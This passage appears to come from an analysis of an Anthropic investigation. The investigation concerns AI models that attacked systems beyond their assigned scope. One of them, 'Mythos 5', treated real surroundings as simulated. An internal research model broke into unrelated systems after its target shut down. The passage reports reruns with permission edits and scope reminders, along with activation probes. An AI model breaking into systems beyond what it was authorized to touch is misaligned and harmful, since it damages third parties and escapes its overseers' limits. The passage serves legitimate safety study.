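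| A record showing a long-established real business | 67 | 17 |
| A banner on the system stating that access is not permitted | 23 | 2 |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 | 0 |

These reruns strongly support the claim that the edits about permission changed what the model did at this point in the transcript. They also help identify which variable mattered, since evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. Anthropic concludes that the attack depended on the model's belief that it was authorized. But both effective edits also contained a prohibition, so the model may have been obeying an order rather than revising a belief. An edit that listed the companies taking part in the exercise, without forbidding anything, would help distinguish these explanations.

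The evidence for a stable relationship is weaker. The investigators inserted into the Mythos 5 transcript a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder's effect depended on how recently the model had read it. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since then.

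Anthropic also used tools that read activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a natural-language autoencoder gave some indication that the surroundings were real. The investigators call this evidence weak and inconclusive, and the CHIVE results support their caution. The investigators didn't report changing any activations, so their assessment doesn't identify an internal variable that caused the attacks.

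Anthropic reports no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task". The best test used a third model, an internal research model that had broken into unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. The investigators reran it with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. When the reruns started at the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. If it had a further purpose in breaking into other systems, it should have had a reason to continue. When the reruns started later, with the model already considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 percent of runs.

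Much of this behavior fits a goal of finishing the task, but it also fits a habit of continuing whatever the model has already begun. The fading effect of the reminder favors habit, while the research model's search for new targets after the first one disappeared looks more like pursuit of a goal. The investigators also built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, but these can't settle the question because every model that did something severely harmful in them had first written, correctly this time, that its surroundings were fake in some way.
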